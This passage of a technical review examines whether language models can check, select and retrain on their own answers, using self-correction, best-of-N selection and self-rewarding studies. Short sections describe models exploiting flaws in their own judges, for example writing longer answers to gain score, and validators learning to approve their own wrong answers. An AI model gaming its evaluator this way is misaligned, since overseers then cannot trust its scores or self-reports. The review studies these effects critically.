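In mathematics, the model's accuracy fell by 11.2 points between attempts before training and rose by 4.4 points after training, an improvement of 15.6 points. Of this improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong answers. In programming, most of the improvement came from corrections.

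The original mathematics model's large loss was also partly due to the prompt, which said that there might be an error "because of lack of understanding of the question". The same model lost only one point with a different method of prompting. A stricter comparison is with ordinary training. A model that Kumar and colleagues trained to give one good answer scored 61.8% on its first attempt, so learning to revise added 2.6 points to the best available result on a test of 500 problems. This is still evidence that a model can learn to benefit from a second attempt, which prompting had rarely achieved.

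### The same error in someone else's text

A model might also fail to correct an error because it doesn't treat its own text as something to check. This is the blind spot that *Self-Correction Bench* measures. If a user writes that 1 + 1 is 3, a model will usually object, but if the same claim is already in the model's own reply, it may simply stop there. The benchmark calculates the blind spot as

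blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in its own text) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's text)

If a model recovers from 80% of the errors in a user's text but only 28% of the same errors in its own, its blind spot is 65%, the relative drop between the two rates. That is about the average for the fourteen open models.

The comparison rules out ignorance as the reason for the difference, because correcting the error takes the same knowledge in both cases. But the cases differ in more than the apparent author. The model starts a new reply after an error in a user's message, whereas after an error in its own text it continues a reply that already looks finished. Adding "Wait" makes it keep writing, which may be why the word helps so much.

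Ken Tsui, who created the benchmark, traces the blind spot to training. In five common collections of example replies, the typical reply contained none of the words that often introduce corrections, such as "Wait" or "Hold on". Two large collections of reasoning traces had medians of 30 and 170 such words per example. When Tsui trained a small Llama model on 5,306 reasoning traces, its blind spot shrank by 76%. Over 98% of the traces had nothing to do with mathematics, yet the model got better at correcting mathematical errors, so it had probably learned a habit of correcting itself rather than more mathematics.

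Tsui also found a direction in the hidden states of two small models that distinguishes the model's text from the user's. Pushing the activations towards "user" made the models correct more of their own errors, while pushing them in a random direction generally didn't. This is better evidence of an unused ability than a probe alone could give. However, the direction represents whose text it is, not whether the text is wrong, so the push may lead the model to form a new judgment rather than use one it had already formed.

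The result is much weaker for natural errors. When models were shown mistakes they had made themselves, presented as a user's text, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on the share of errors they had the knowledge to catch. The rest may reflect missing knowledge or a failure to apply it, and the test can't be used to distinguish the two. Planted errors are often ones the model wouldn't have made, so they are easier for it to notice.

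Every item in the benchmark also contains an error. A model could therefore score well by treating everything it had written as suspect, and the scores don't show how many right answers "Wait" would turn into wrong ones. Huang's results suggest that this number can be large.

### Checking inside a reasoning trace

Models trained to reason before answering often write "Wait" without prompting, and their blind spot on the benchmark was small or negative. For Qwen3-14B, average accuracy after a planted error in its own text was 12% with reasoning off and 84% with it on. Adding "Wait" with reasoning off raised accuracy to 87%. Reasoning models can evidently recover from errors in their own text, so the 2023 conclusion is too broad to cover them.

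*First Try Matters* (2025) found that the reflections in reasoning traces mostly confirm what the model has already concluded. Cutting them short saved many tokens with little loss of accuracy, although including reflections in the training data did help. A high rate of confirmation isn't a fault in itself, because if a model's first conclusion is right 90% of the time, a perfect check would confirm it 90% of the time. The share of wrong conclusions that the model goes on to change would be a more useful measure.

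It is also hard to say which steps count as checks. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) counts a step as a reflection only if the model explicitly refers to its own reasoning, for example by writing that its approach might be wrong. This definition misses checks in which the model repeats a calculation by another method without commenting on it, and it may count steps in which the model writes "I should check" but doesn't go on to check anything.

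In theory, even a mediocre check can help if the model applies it to each step. *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (2025) derives conditions under which this works, and finds that the model doesn't need to be a strong judge as long as both kinds of wrong verdict are rare enough. A simplified case shows why. Suppose a model gets a step right with probability p, accepts right steps with probability c and wrong ones with probability d, and keeps making fresh attempts until it accepts one. The accepted step is then right with probability

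p′ = pc / (pc + (1 − p)d)

p′ is higher than p whenever c is higher than d. If p is 0.9, c is 0.8 and d is 0.4, then p′ is about 0.95. The chance of getting all ten steps of a solution right rises from 35% to 58%, even though the model accepts 40% of wrong steps. When the model rejects a right step here, it only has to make another attempt, because it can produce the right step again.

Real attempts aren't fresh in this sense. By the same reasoning, GPT-4's measured rates in the Game of 24 imply that 15 rounds would raise accuracy from 5% to about 26%, but accuracy fell to 3%. GPT-4 probably couldn't solve some of the problems however often it tried. Its earlier attempts and often mistaken criticisms also stayed in the prompt, where they could mislead it. It may also have judged its own wrong solutions less accurately than those in the separate test.

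*More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) reports that in small models, including ones trained to reason, longer output during self-correction is associated with lower accuracy. The length may not cause the errors, since hard questions tend to produce both long replies and wrong ones.

The design of *AhaPro* (2026), a set of picture puzzles, could separate some of these causes. It lets a model reason until it runs into a conflict, then has it continue with or without its earlier reasoning, and with or without a separate search for other candidate answers. If deleting the earlier reasoning helps, the model's commitment to that reasoning was holding it back. If only the search helps, noticing the conflict wasn't enough, and the model also needed a better answer.

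## Experiments that use a model's verdicts to choose among its answers

In selection, the model writes several answers to the same question, a validator judges them, and the software returns one unchanged. Unlike revision, selection doesn't require the model to write something better after finding a fault. If the verdicts help identify the right answers, the chosen answers should be right more often than a single sample.

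In best-of-N selection, the software draws N answers by random sampling, because greedy decoding would normally give the same answer every time. The validator scores each answer, and the software keeps the highest-scoring one. Rejection sampling instead keeps every answer that scores above a cut-off. The cut-off can be fixed, such as a score of 8 out of 10, or relative, such as the top fifth of the answers to each question.

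### How much a fallible validator recovers

Suppose a model samples four answers to a question, and each independently has a 40% chance of being right. The chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87%. A perfect validator would pick a right answer whenever there was one, so it would reach 87% accuracy, the highest possible when choosing among four samples.

Now take a validator that accepts 80% of right answers (its hit rate) and 30% of wrong ones (its false-alarm rate). The software picks at random among the accepted answers, or among all four if the validator rejects them all. Of all samples, 32% are right and accepted, and 18% are wrong and accepted, so an accepted answer is right 64% of the time. The validator rejects all four in 0.5⁴, or about 6%, of cases, and a random pick is then right only 16% of the time. The chosen answer is therefore right with probability

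0.9375 × 0.64 + 0.0625 × 0.16 = 0.61

Selection raises accuracy from 40% for a single sample to 61%, compared with a ceiling of 87%. The gain would vary with the validator.

| Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Chosen answer right, 4 samples | Chosen answer right, very many samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 40% | 40% |
| 80% | 30% | 61% | 64% |
| 95% | 30% | 65% | 68% |
| 80% | 10% | 74% | 84% |
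| 100% | 0% | 87% | 100% |

In the first row, endorsement bias makes the verdicts useless. In the next three rows, drawing more samples soon stops helping because the share of wrong answers among the accepted ones stays the same. Reducing false alarms also helps much more here than accepting the last few right answers.

The calculation assumes that all questions are equally hard. If the model instead always gets 40% of the questions right and always gets the rest wrong, its average is still 40%, but the ceiling is also 40%, so no validator can help.

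### Judging an answer and naming its fault

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, used selection to measure three abilities on one scale. They trained each model to answer questions, to judge whether an answer has a flaw, and to write a critique that names one. They then compared the average quality of one sample with the quality of the better of two, as determined by either the model's judgments or its critiques. A person checked each critique of a summary, and a program checked the critiques in artificial tasks. An answer counted as poor if its critique was valid and serious.

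Both methods usually beat a single sample, except on tasks the model couldn't do at all. Judgments worked better than critiques for summarizing one aspect of a text and for 3-SAT, a logic puzzle that requires making every condition in a list true. On these two tasks, the models seemed to detect poor answers without being able to say what was wrong with them. As models improved, this difference stayed about the same for summaries. Critiques worked better for adding six-digit numbers and for RACE, a set of reading-comprehension questions.

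Critiques have an advantage over the model's own judgment because the program discards invalid ones. An invented fault therefore can't make a right sum lose to a wrong one, whereas the model's own judgment could wrongly reject the right sum. Suppose a critic finds a real fault in 60% of wrong sums and invents one for every right sum. If a coin toss settles the cases where no valid critique remains, choosing between one right and one wrong sum this way would still give the right one 80% of the time. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge this advantage but expect it to be small for larger models.

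On summaries, judgments may have had an advantage over critiques, because a model could learn that certain workers' writing styles go with flawed summaries and mark a summary down for its style without knowing of any flaw. The better performance of judgments is therefore not clear proof that the model has knowledge it fails to put into words. The critiques did help workers find flaws that other workers had planted in summaries. They found 45% of the flaws with a model's critiques and 27% without.

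### Choosing no better than at random

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, tested 14 models on school mathematics, trivia, questions that invite misconceptions, and open-ended instructions. Each model wrote several answers at a temperature of 0.7, then saw them in a numbered list and chose the one it judged best. The study compared this choice with an answer drawn at random from the same list. The chosen answers were significantly better in only two of 55 comparisons, both on trivia. Llama 2 70B improved from 53.2% to 56.4% and GPT-3.5 from 67.1% to 69.2%.

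The largest change was for Llama 2 7B on trivia, where the score fell from 37.1% to 20.2%. A model with no judgment would have stayed at about 37.1%, so something other than a lack of judgment must have lowered the score. Jiang and colleagues gave a model the score of its worst candidate when it didn't reply with a valid number, which may account for the fall.

The null hypothesis is that choosing is no better than generating, so a real gain too small for the test to detect counts in favour of that hypothesis. Llama 2 70B gained 2.2 points in mathematics with p = 0.12, which implies a standard error of nearly two points, so the test would often miss a true gain of two or three points. For four of the strongest models (two versions of Llama 3 70B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4), 14 of the 15 differences were positive. This suggests a small real gain, although the 15 results aren't independent.

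Adding worked examples or reasoning to the prompt didn't change the results much, but using wrong answers that were easier to spot did. When the researchers replaced each wrong candidate on trivia questions with the right answer to a different question, the models chose far better than at random. They could evidently handle the format, so their difficulty was in telling their own mistakes from correct answers.

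Two Flan models, which had learned to fill gaps in text rather than only to predict the next token, gained four to six points on trivia and on the misconception questions. Jiang and colleagues suggest that next-token training may favour generating over judging, but they warn that the Flan models also differ from the others in other ways.

### A measure of the gain from selection

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured the same kind of gain more precisely, with 128 answers per question. For a generator f and a verifier g, which may be the same model, they define

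gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f)

J(f) is the average accuracy of the generator's answers, û_g is the verifier's score for an answer, and w turns that score into a weight. In rejection sampling, the weight is 1 above the cut-off and 0 below it, so the gap is the accuracy of the kept answers minus the accuracy of all answers. The paper's name for this is the generation–verification gap, but "selection gain" is clearer because the quantity isn't the difference between judging and generating accuracy.

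A model that is 99% accurate can gain at most one percentage point. The relative gain accounts for this by dividing the gain on each question by the share of answers that were initially wrong, then averaging over the questions. Raising accuracy on a question from 60% to 64% is a relative gain of 10%, and so is raising it from 90% to 91%.

The researchers tested models that had no assistant training. In one verification method, the model reasoned and then scored the answer from 1 to 10. In another, the score was the probability the model assigned to "Correct" as a one-word verdict. The table gives results in school mathematics for four sizes of Qwen 2, where 0.5B means 0.5 billion parameters. To be selected, an answer had to score at least 8 with the first method or be in the top fifth for its question with the second.

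| Size | Accuracy of all answers | Gain in points, reasoned score | Relative gain, reasoned score | Gain in points, one-word verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 26.2% | 0.6 | 1.6% | 3.4 |
| 1.5B | 48.8% | 2.8 | 10.0% | 5.3 |
| 7B | 76.4% | 2.0 | 13.7% | 4.7 |
| 72B | 81.7% | 2.1 | 14.3% | 2.4 |

Song and colleagues report that the relative gain under reasoned scores rises steadily, perhaps in proportion to the logarithm of the computation used to train the model. The gain in points doesn't rise steadily. The published figures for the relative gain include at least one exception, a fall from 6.9% for the 4B version of Qwen 1.5 to 5.5% for the 7B version. Two of the three assistant-trained model families they tried didn't show the trend.

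A rising relative gain doesn't by itself show that larger models judge better. For a question with accuracy a, hit rate h and false-alarm rate f, rejection sampling gives

relative gain = a(h − f) / (ah + (1 − a)f)

With h at 0.8 and f at 0.3, this is 40% when the generator is right 40% of the time and 57% when it is right 80% of the time, even though the validator is equally good in both cases. A better test kept the generator fixed and changed only the verifier, and more capable verifiers produced larger gains. When the verifier was fixed instead, stronger generators gained less, presumably because their errors are harder to spot.

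The paper also states that small models can't improve in this way, and names three of them. The figures support this for Qwen 1.5 0.5B, which lost accuracy under six of eight settings. But Qwen 2 0.5B gained up to 4.6 points with one-word verdicts, and Llama 2 7B gained about 2. One-word verdicts were also less reliable. Keeping the top fifth of answers by one-word verdict lowered Qwen 1.5 14B's accuracy by 5.6 points, while using reasoned scores raised it by 1.7. How useful a model's verdicts on its own answers appear can depend on how the researcher asks for them.

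Selection barely helped on Natural Questions, a set of questions with short factual answers, where every Qwen 2 model gained less than one point. Song and colleagues suggest that judging a fact takes the same knowledge as producing it. However, they used only one-word verdicts on these questions, and when Davidson and colleagues tested models on invented facts, the models went through a stage at which they could recognize the facts but not produce them.

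Sudoku gave the opposite result. On four-by-four puzzles, using the model's own verdicts to choose among its answers raised the accuracy of Qwen 2 72B from 8.8% to 25.8% but didn't help the smaller Qwen 2 models. The smaller models apparently couldn't check a completed grid, even though this is easy in theory.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Both studies tested the original Llama models on the same mathematics questions, so their results can be compared directly. The table gives gains over a random sample in percentage points.

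| Model | Choosing from a list (Jiang) | Reasoned score of at least 8 (Song) | Top fifth by one-word verdict (Song) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | −0.6 | 0.3 | 2.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.2 | 3.4 | 4.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | −3.6 | 2.1 | 5.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.1 | 2.6 | 4.5 |

The gains in the last two columns are modest, and many are about as small as those that Jiang and colleagues couldn't distinguish from chance. The studies therefore disagree mainly about how to describe their results.

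The verification method still seems to matter, because choosing from a list, which requires the model to compare several long solutions in one prompt, gave the lowest result for every model. But Jiang and colleagues found little difference when they scored the answers separately, so the list can't be the whole explanation. Song and colleagues also reported results at the cut-offs that had worked best, which may make their method look slightly better than it is.

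The remaining differences come from the mix of tasks and models. A validator can follow the steps of a mathematical solution, but it has little to check in a trivia answer. A study that includes many small models and factual questions will therefore find little benefit on average, even if large models gain reliably in mathematics.

### A game between generator and validator

The methods above let the validator overrule the generator. In *The Consensus Game*, Jacob, Shen and colleagues (2023) instead looked for answers that both roles support. In their game, a virtual coin toss determines whether the generator should give a correct or an incorrect answer. The generator receives the result and picks an answer from a fixed list. The validator receives only the answer and guesses the result of the toss. Both score 1 if the guess is right and 0 otherwise.

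Agreement alone doesn't make the answers true. Asked where Barack Obama was born, the two players could agree to use "Nairobi" for correct and "Honolulu" for incorrect, and they would win every round. The researchers therefore penalize each player for moving away from the probabilities that the language model gave at the start. The players adjust to each other over 5,000 rounds, and the model itself doesn't change. In the long run, the generator's probability for an answer y is proportional to

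first(y) × exp(v(y) / 2λ)

where first(y) is its starting probability, v(y) is the validator's average probability that y is correct, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers used λ = 0.1. Suppose the generator starts with 0.5 for Chicago and 0.3 for Honolulu, and the validator's averages are 0.6 and 0.8. Honolulu then gains a factor of e, about 2.7, relative to Chicago, which is enough to put it first. The validator adjusts to the generator in the same way.

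The starting probabilities already include a correction for how likely each answer is when the model is prompted for an incorrect one, like the correction Rodriguez and colleagues later derived. The table shows the percentage of multiple-choice questions that two sizes of the first LLaMA model answered correctly. In the HHH test, the model chooses the reply that is more helpful, honest and harmless.

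| Test and model | Generator | Corrected generator | Validator | Validator after the game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, 7B | 30.4 | 30.5 | 40.4 | 39.9 |
| MMLU, 13B | 41.7 | 41.7 | 41.9 | 45.1 |
| ARC Challenge (science), 7B | 47.3 | 56.5 | 42.7 | 58.3 |
| RACE High (reading), 13B | 47.9 | 58.9 | 55.1 | 62.8 |
| HHH, 13B | 60.2 | 57.9 | 69.2 | 61.1 |

On most tests, the game did better than either role alone. But on ARC Challenge, the correction applied before the game accounted for 9 of the 11 points gained over the plain generator. On HHH, the 13B model was better as a validator than as a generator, and the game lost most of that advantage by moving the validator's judgments towards the generator's. Changing the penalties brought the score back to 70.6%, but a user would have to know in advance which role to trust. In school mathematics, the 13B model scored 23.0% after the game and 22.5%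 with a majority vote over the same answers, a difference small enough to be noise.

### Many judges in place of one

More recent work adds verifiers to improve selection. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B write 100 answers per question and had 33 other open models score them. Some of the scorers were language models acting as judges, and others were reward models, trained specifically to score answers. The generator is no longer judging its own answers here, and the other models may have information it lacks.

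A plain average of the scores gives inaccurate judges as much influence as accurate ones. Weaver estimates how accurate each judge is and weights its scores accordingly. It needs the true answers for only 1% of the questions. The rest of the estimate comes from how often the judges agree. If two judges make independent errors, they can agree more often than chance only if both judges' verdicts depend on which answers are right, so the amount of agreement indicates their accuracy.

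The percentages below are averages over four sets of mathematics and exam questions. The last column shows what share of the gap between a single sample and the ceiling each method closes.

| Method | Correct | Distance recovered |
|---|---|---|
| One sample | 68.4% | – |
| One model verifying its own answers | 68.2% | none |
| Majority vote | 72.2% | 16% |
| Weaver | 87.7% | 82% |
| Perfect selection from 100 answers | 91.9% | 100% |

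(The paper reports an average of 66.9% for self-verification, but its four scores average 68.2%.) Three of the four sets are multiple-choice, so some right answers among the 100 are lucky guesses, which inflates the ceiling somewhat. Even so, Weaver's result shows that the generator often writes a right answer that other models can identify. It isn't evidence that the generator could have identified that answer itself, and the generator's own verdicts didn't help in this test.

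A single model can get some of the benefit of combining verdicts. When Song and colleagues kept only answers that passed three different verification methods, Qwen 2 72B gained 3.7 points, compared with at most 2.5 with any one method.

### Shared errors and preference for one's own text

Combining verdicts helps most when their errors are independent. The validator in the first example accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If it judges each answer three times and its errors are independent, a majority vote accepts 90% of right answers and 22% of wrong ones. This raises the accuracy of choosing among four samples from 61% to 69%. If the validator makes the same mistake every time, the extra verdicts don't improve selection. A model may both generate and approve a false claim because it learned that claim as fact.

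Different models can share errors too. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that each added judge helped less than the one before, and they attribute this partly to biases the judges share on hard questions. Such biases could also distort Weaver's estimates of the judges' accuracy, since two judges that make the same mistakes agree often and so look accurate.

Models may also favour their own writing. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* that models could to some extent tell their own text from that of others, and that the better a model was at this, the more it favoured its own text. This bias matters less in best-of-N selection from a single model than when a model compares its work with someone else's, because every candidate is the model's own and a bonus they all receive doesn't change their order.

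Song and colleagues found that models most often gave their own answers 10 out of 10, yet removing the low-scoring answers still improved accuracy for medium and large models. A strong model that prefers its own answer to a weaker model's will often be right, so favouring one's own answer isn't always a bias.

### What a gain from selection proves

If using a model's own verdicts to choose among its answers works better than picking an answer at random, the verdicts contained usable information that a single sample didn't express. Selection can fail even when the verdicts contain such information, because the samples were all alike, the prompt was poor, or the study was too small to detect the gain.

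A gain over a random sample also doesn't show that the validator's verdicts contain information beyond the generator's own probabilities, because a validator that merely prefers the most common answer can produce a gain too. A majority vote picks that answer without any verdicts, so it is a stricter baseline. An even stricter test would use only questions on which the model's most common answer is wrong. If the verdicts pick out the right answer to those questions more often than chance, they contain information that counting the model's answers can't supply.

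## Experiments that train the generator on the model's own verdicts

Selection leaves the model unchanged, so the model has to generate and judge several answers for every question. Researchers can also use the verdicts to train the model, then check whether its single answers improve. If they do, and the training used no reference answers or judgments from another model, the verdicts probably contained useful information that the model's ordinary answers didn't express.

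The answers could also improve for reasons unrelated to the verdicts. Extra training on a task can teach a model the expected format, so a fair experiment also trains a copy of the model on unfiltered answers. Training may also just make the model give its most common answer more consistently, which doesn't require verdicts.

### Training on answers the model accepts

Li and colleagues call their method consistency fine-tuning. The model answers the questions in their benchmark and judges the answers, and the researchers discard every pair in which the two roles disagree. They then train the model to make the remaining pairs more likely, by maximizing the average of

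log p(answer | generator prompt) + log p(verdict | validator prompt)

The trained model then produces new pairs for the next round, in which the researchers train the original model again from the start.

To see why this could help, suppose 60 of 100 answers are right, and the validator accepts 80% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. It keeps 48 right answers and 12 wrong ones, so the training answers are 80% right instead of 60%. But the 12 wrong answers come with the verdict "True", and the model learns those verdicts too.

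Alpaca-30B's consistency rose from about 60% to 94% in three rounds. Part of that rise came from letting the model reason on the two arithmetic tasks, which helped raise the starting figure to 65.1%. The table gives averages over the six tasks, and its last two columns are calculated from the published scores.

| Alpaca-30B | Consistency | Generator score | Validator accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.1% | 63.9% | 79.9% |
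| Trained on all pairs, unfiltered | 63.4% | 64.2% | 81.1% |
| Consistency fine-tuning, round 1 | 85.9% | 76.4% | 87.2% |
| Round 2 | 93.0% | 77.5% | 88.3% |
| Round 3 | 94.1% | 73.9% | 88.4% |

Training on unfiltered pairs barely changed the generator, so the 12.5-point gain in the first round came from the filter rather than the additional training. On plan arithmetic, where the original validator was far more accurate than the generator, the generator's accuracy rose from 44% to 63%. On trivia, where the two roles started about equally accurate, it rose by less than a point. Li and colleagues explain that the filtered data mostly reflect the stronger role, so training improves the weaker one.

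Nearly half of the average gain came from the prompt prioritization task, where the generator's score rose from 42% to 78%. The model may have learned from this task that the persona takes priority over the assignment. The method was also less reliable in a smaller model, Alpaca-7B, where consistency on style transfer rose from 61% to 82% but the quality of the rewrites fell slightly.

### When agreement rises faster than accuracy

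In the third round, average consistency rose by another point while the generator's score fell by more than three. The trivia results show how this can happen. Over the three rounds, consistency on trivia rose from 79.9% to 96.4%, but the share of right answers rose only from 66.3% to 67.5%. If the model confirms 96.4% of its answers and only 67.5% are right, then at least 28.9% are wrong answers that it confirms. (The scoring required an exact match, so some of these may be right answers in different words.)

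Plan arithmetic is more worrying. After round 3, the generator solved 47.5% of the problems, yet consistency was 97.0%. Half of the requests ask for wrong equations. Even if the validator handled all of those perfectly, it must have accepted about 94% of the attempted solutions to reach that score. At least 46.5 of every 100 attempts were therefore wrong but accepted, so the validator accepted nearly nine in ten of the wrong solutions.

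The validator's reported accuracy on this task was 96.3%, which seems to contradict this. Both figures can be correct if the researchers measured the validator's accuracy on equations other than the model's own attempts, or scored the generator under different conditions. In the first case, the model could still check arithmetic in general but had learned to approve its own mistakes.

The training objective pushes the validator toward accepting wrong answers, because each one that passes the filter trains it to say "True" to similar answers. In the next round it rejects fewer of them, so the filter removes fewer errors. In ordinary arithmetic, the validator's accuracy fell from 86.9% after round 1 to 82.9% after round 3, while consistency rose from 82.6% to 96.5%.

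### Training on the model's own scores

A yes-or-no filter can't distinguish a good essay from an excellent one. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had Llama 2 70B score its own answers from 0 to 5 instead. For each prompt, the model wrote four answers and scored each three times. The researchers then trained the model to favour the answer with the highest average score over the one with the lowest.

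They used direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method for training on such pairs. Its loss for a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l is

loss = −log σ(β × [log p(w)/p(l) − log p₀(w)/p₀(l)])

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), p is the model in training, p₀ is the model before that round, and β controls how far the model should move from p₀. The first version below learned only from examples written or ranked by people, and the next two also learned from the model's own scores.

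| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against GPT-4 Turbo, judged by GPT-4 | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Average answer length | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| Pairs of answers ranked as people ranked them | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| School mathematics | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
| Natural Questions (short facts) | 35.5% | 33.1% | 31.9% |
| ARC Challenge (science) | 57.5% | 54.5% | 53.1% |

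The win rate doubled, but so did the length of the answers, and judges often prefer longer answers. The researchers compared answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model had written them, and their preferences agreed with GPT-4's. This makes it less likely that a quirk of GPT-4 explains the higher win rate, but people can also favour longer answers.

On the three tests with definite answers, accuracy fell in both rounds of self-training. Yuan and colleagues plausibly suggest that the training prompts had little to do with these tests. They also say the method mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that existing self-rewarding methods perform poorly in mathematics, and proposes having the model judge each step of a solution.

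The experiment also depended on outside judgments. The model first learned from 3,200 human-written examples and 1,630 examples of scoring, which the researchers kept only if the scores agreed with human rankings. Claude 2, another company's model, helped decide when to stop each round of training. Most of the improvement in judging came from the human data. The scoring examples raised the judge's agreement with people from 65.1% to 78.7%, and the two rounds of self-training added only three points.

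A model that trains on its own scores can also learn to exploit faults in the judge. If the judge gives long answers an extra half point, the model can gain that half point by writing more. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes a method called Meta-Rewarding that is meant to prevent this. The model also grades its own grading and trains on the results, so that the judge improves along with the answers. The method includes a separate correction for length. But the same model still grades the grading, so it may share the judge's mistakes.

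### Preferred answers that remain less likely

Training on preferences doesn't guarantee that a model will assign the preferred answer a higher probability. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) tested four open models already trained on preferences. On a set of human preferences, the models gave the preferred answer the higher probability only 40–42% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

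Length explains some of this. Preferred answers are usually longer, and each extra token lowers the probability of the whole answer, so a good long answer can be less likely than a poor short one. When Chen and colleagues divided the log-probabilities by length, the models ranked 53–54% of the pairs correctly, which is still close to chance. Perfect training on the same objective would typically have reached 73–98%.

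The DPO loss helps explain the rest. It falls as the model moves towards the preferred answer from where it started, even if the rejected answer stays more likely. Suppose the log-probability of the preferred answer starts 20 below that of the rejected one, and β is 0.1. The loss starts at 0.69. If training narrows the gap to 5, the loss falls to 0.20, but the preferred answer is still about 150 times less likely. Reversing the order would require closing the remaining gap, which would lower the loss only to 0.13. Chen and colleagues found that DPO rarely reversed an order that was wrong at the start.

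These were human preferences about answers from existing datasets, so the result doesn't measure how well self-rewarding works. But Yuan and colleagues used the same loss with the same β, so their model could score one answer above another, train on that judgment, and still be more likely to write the answer it scored lower. Chen and colleagues also found that a model's wins against other models rose with its ranking accuracy early in training, but later the two moved in opposite directions. A model with low ranking accuracy can therefore still write good answers.

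### Aligning two rankings

In the main version of *RankAlign*, Rodriguez and colleagues train the validator directly to match the generator's ranking. If the generator gives "mammal" after "poodle" a higher log-probability than "fruit" after "olive", the model learns to say "Yes" more readily to the first pair. This raised the correlation between generator and validator by an average of 0.32. The training makes verdicts reflect the generator's probabilities more closely, but it can't show that the verdicts contained anything the generator lacked.

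The reverse version is the relevant test here because it trains the generator to follow the validator. For two question–answer pairs, where the validator is more confident in the first, the loss is

loss = −log σ(β × [log p(answer 1 | question 1) − log p(answer 2 | question 2)])

The results below are for Gemma-2-2B. The generator's score is 100 if the first token of the right answer is always the most likely token, and 50 if it is always the second most likely.

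| Task | Correlation before | Correlation after | Generator's score before | Generator's score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a category | 0.76 | 0.87 | 19.4 | 43.1 |
| Synonyms | 0.58 | 0.47 | 17.9 | 19.2 |
| Last word of a passage | 0.06 | 0.11 | 79.0 | 68.8 |
| Trivia | 0.19 | 0.30 | 52.8 | 17.0 |

Training on the validator's ranking helped the generator name categories, though ordinary training on right answers raised the score much further, to 72.7. On trivia, training on the ranking did great damage. A likely reason is that every trivia answer in the data was right, so the loss always compared a right answer to one question with a right answer to another. The model can reduce that loss by making the second answer less likely, which it shouldn't do. The main version did even worse on trivia, lowering the generator's score to 9.6.

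In 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues tried to fix these problems with FLORA (Frequency-corrected Learning of Ordered Rank Alignment). It always trains the generator to follow the validator, compares only answers to the same question, and uses the corrected generator score from their theorem about a consistent agent. The loss has three parts:

loss = −log σ(s(y⁺) − s(y⁻)) + λ_G × L_G + λ_V × L_V

Here y⁺ is the answer the validator rates higher, and s is the generator's log-probability minus the correction for how common the answer is. L_G trains the generator on answers known to be right, and L_V trains the validator on known verdicts, so FLORA also uses true labels. The weights λ_G and λ_V set how much those labels count.

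The table gives the AUC of the corrected generator score, which measures how well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones. FLORA has two versions, one for each form of the correction, and the last column gives the better result.

| Task and model | Original | True labels only | RankAlign | FLORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions), Gemma 2 9B | 0.782 | 0.744 | 0.749 | 0.851 |
| IFEval, Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.693 | 0.731 | 0.754 | 0.796 |
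| HumanEval (programs), Gemma 4 31B | 0.729 | 0.845 | 0.869 | 0.942 |
| HumanEval, Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.657 | 0.941 | 0.902 | 0.889 |
| Members of a category, Gemma 2 9B | 0.812 | 0.881 | 0.916 | 0.925 |
| Members of a category, Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.735 | 0.826 | 0.882 | 0.882 |

FLORA beat training on labels alone by 4 to 11 points in five of the six cases, and the validators mostly kept their accuracy. The correlation between generator and validator rose, for example from 0.22 to 0.76 for Gemma on HumanEval.

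The comparison doesn't show how many of those 4 to 11 points come from the model's verdicts. When a pair has labels, FLORA keeps it only if the labels don't contradict the validator's order. It therefore trains the generator to lower the scores of answers known to be wrong, while the labels-only method trains it only on right answers. A better control would order each pair by its labels and ignore the verdicts.

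Another problem on HumanEval is that the correct programs have capitalized variable names. A model trained on these programs can learn to treat capitals as a sign of correctness, which also works on the test programs. This shortcut may be why training on labels alone raised Qwen from 0.657 to 0.941.

All of these scores also come from ranking a fixed list of answers. A right answer's corrected score can rise because the answer has become less common elsewhere, even if the model is no more likely to give it. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that they don't show any effect on the answer the model gives under greedy decoding. FLORA makes the two roles agree more about candidate answers, but we don't yet know whether users would get better answers.

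### Sharpening what the model already prefers

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) proposes an explanation, called sharpening, for how self-training can improve a model without giving it new facts about the world. The model already scores good answers highly but doesn't reliably produce them, so finding one before training takes many samples. Training moves probability towards the answers with the highest scores.

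Their mathematical results use the simplest possible score, the log-probability the model gives to the whole answer. As in the earlier example of greedy decoding, an answer with probability 0.36 can lose to one with 0.30 because its first word is less likely. Sharpening trains the model to give the first answer. One way is to draw many answers, keep the most likely and train on it. Another is to reward the model for likely answers, with a penalty β for moving away from its original probabilities. The best possible result is then

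p_new(y) ∝ p(y)^(1 + 1/β)

With β = 0.1, the ratio between 0.36 and 0.30 grows from 1.2 to about 7.4. Greedy decoding always finds an answer whose probability is above one half, because all the answers that depart from it at any token have less probability combined than it does.

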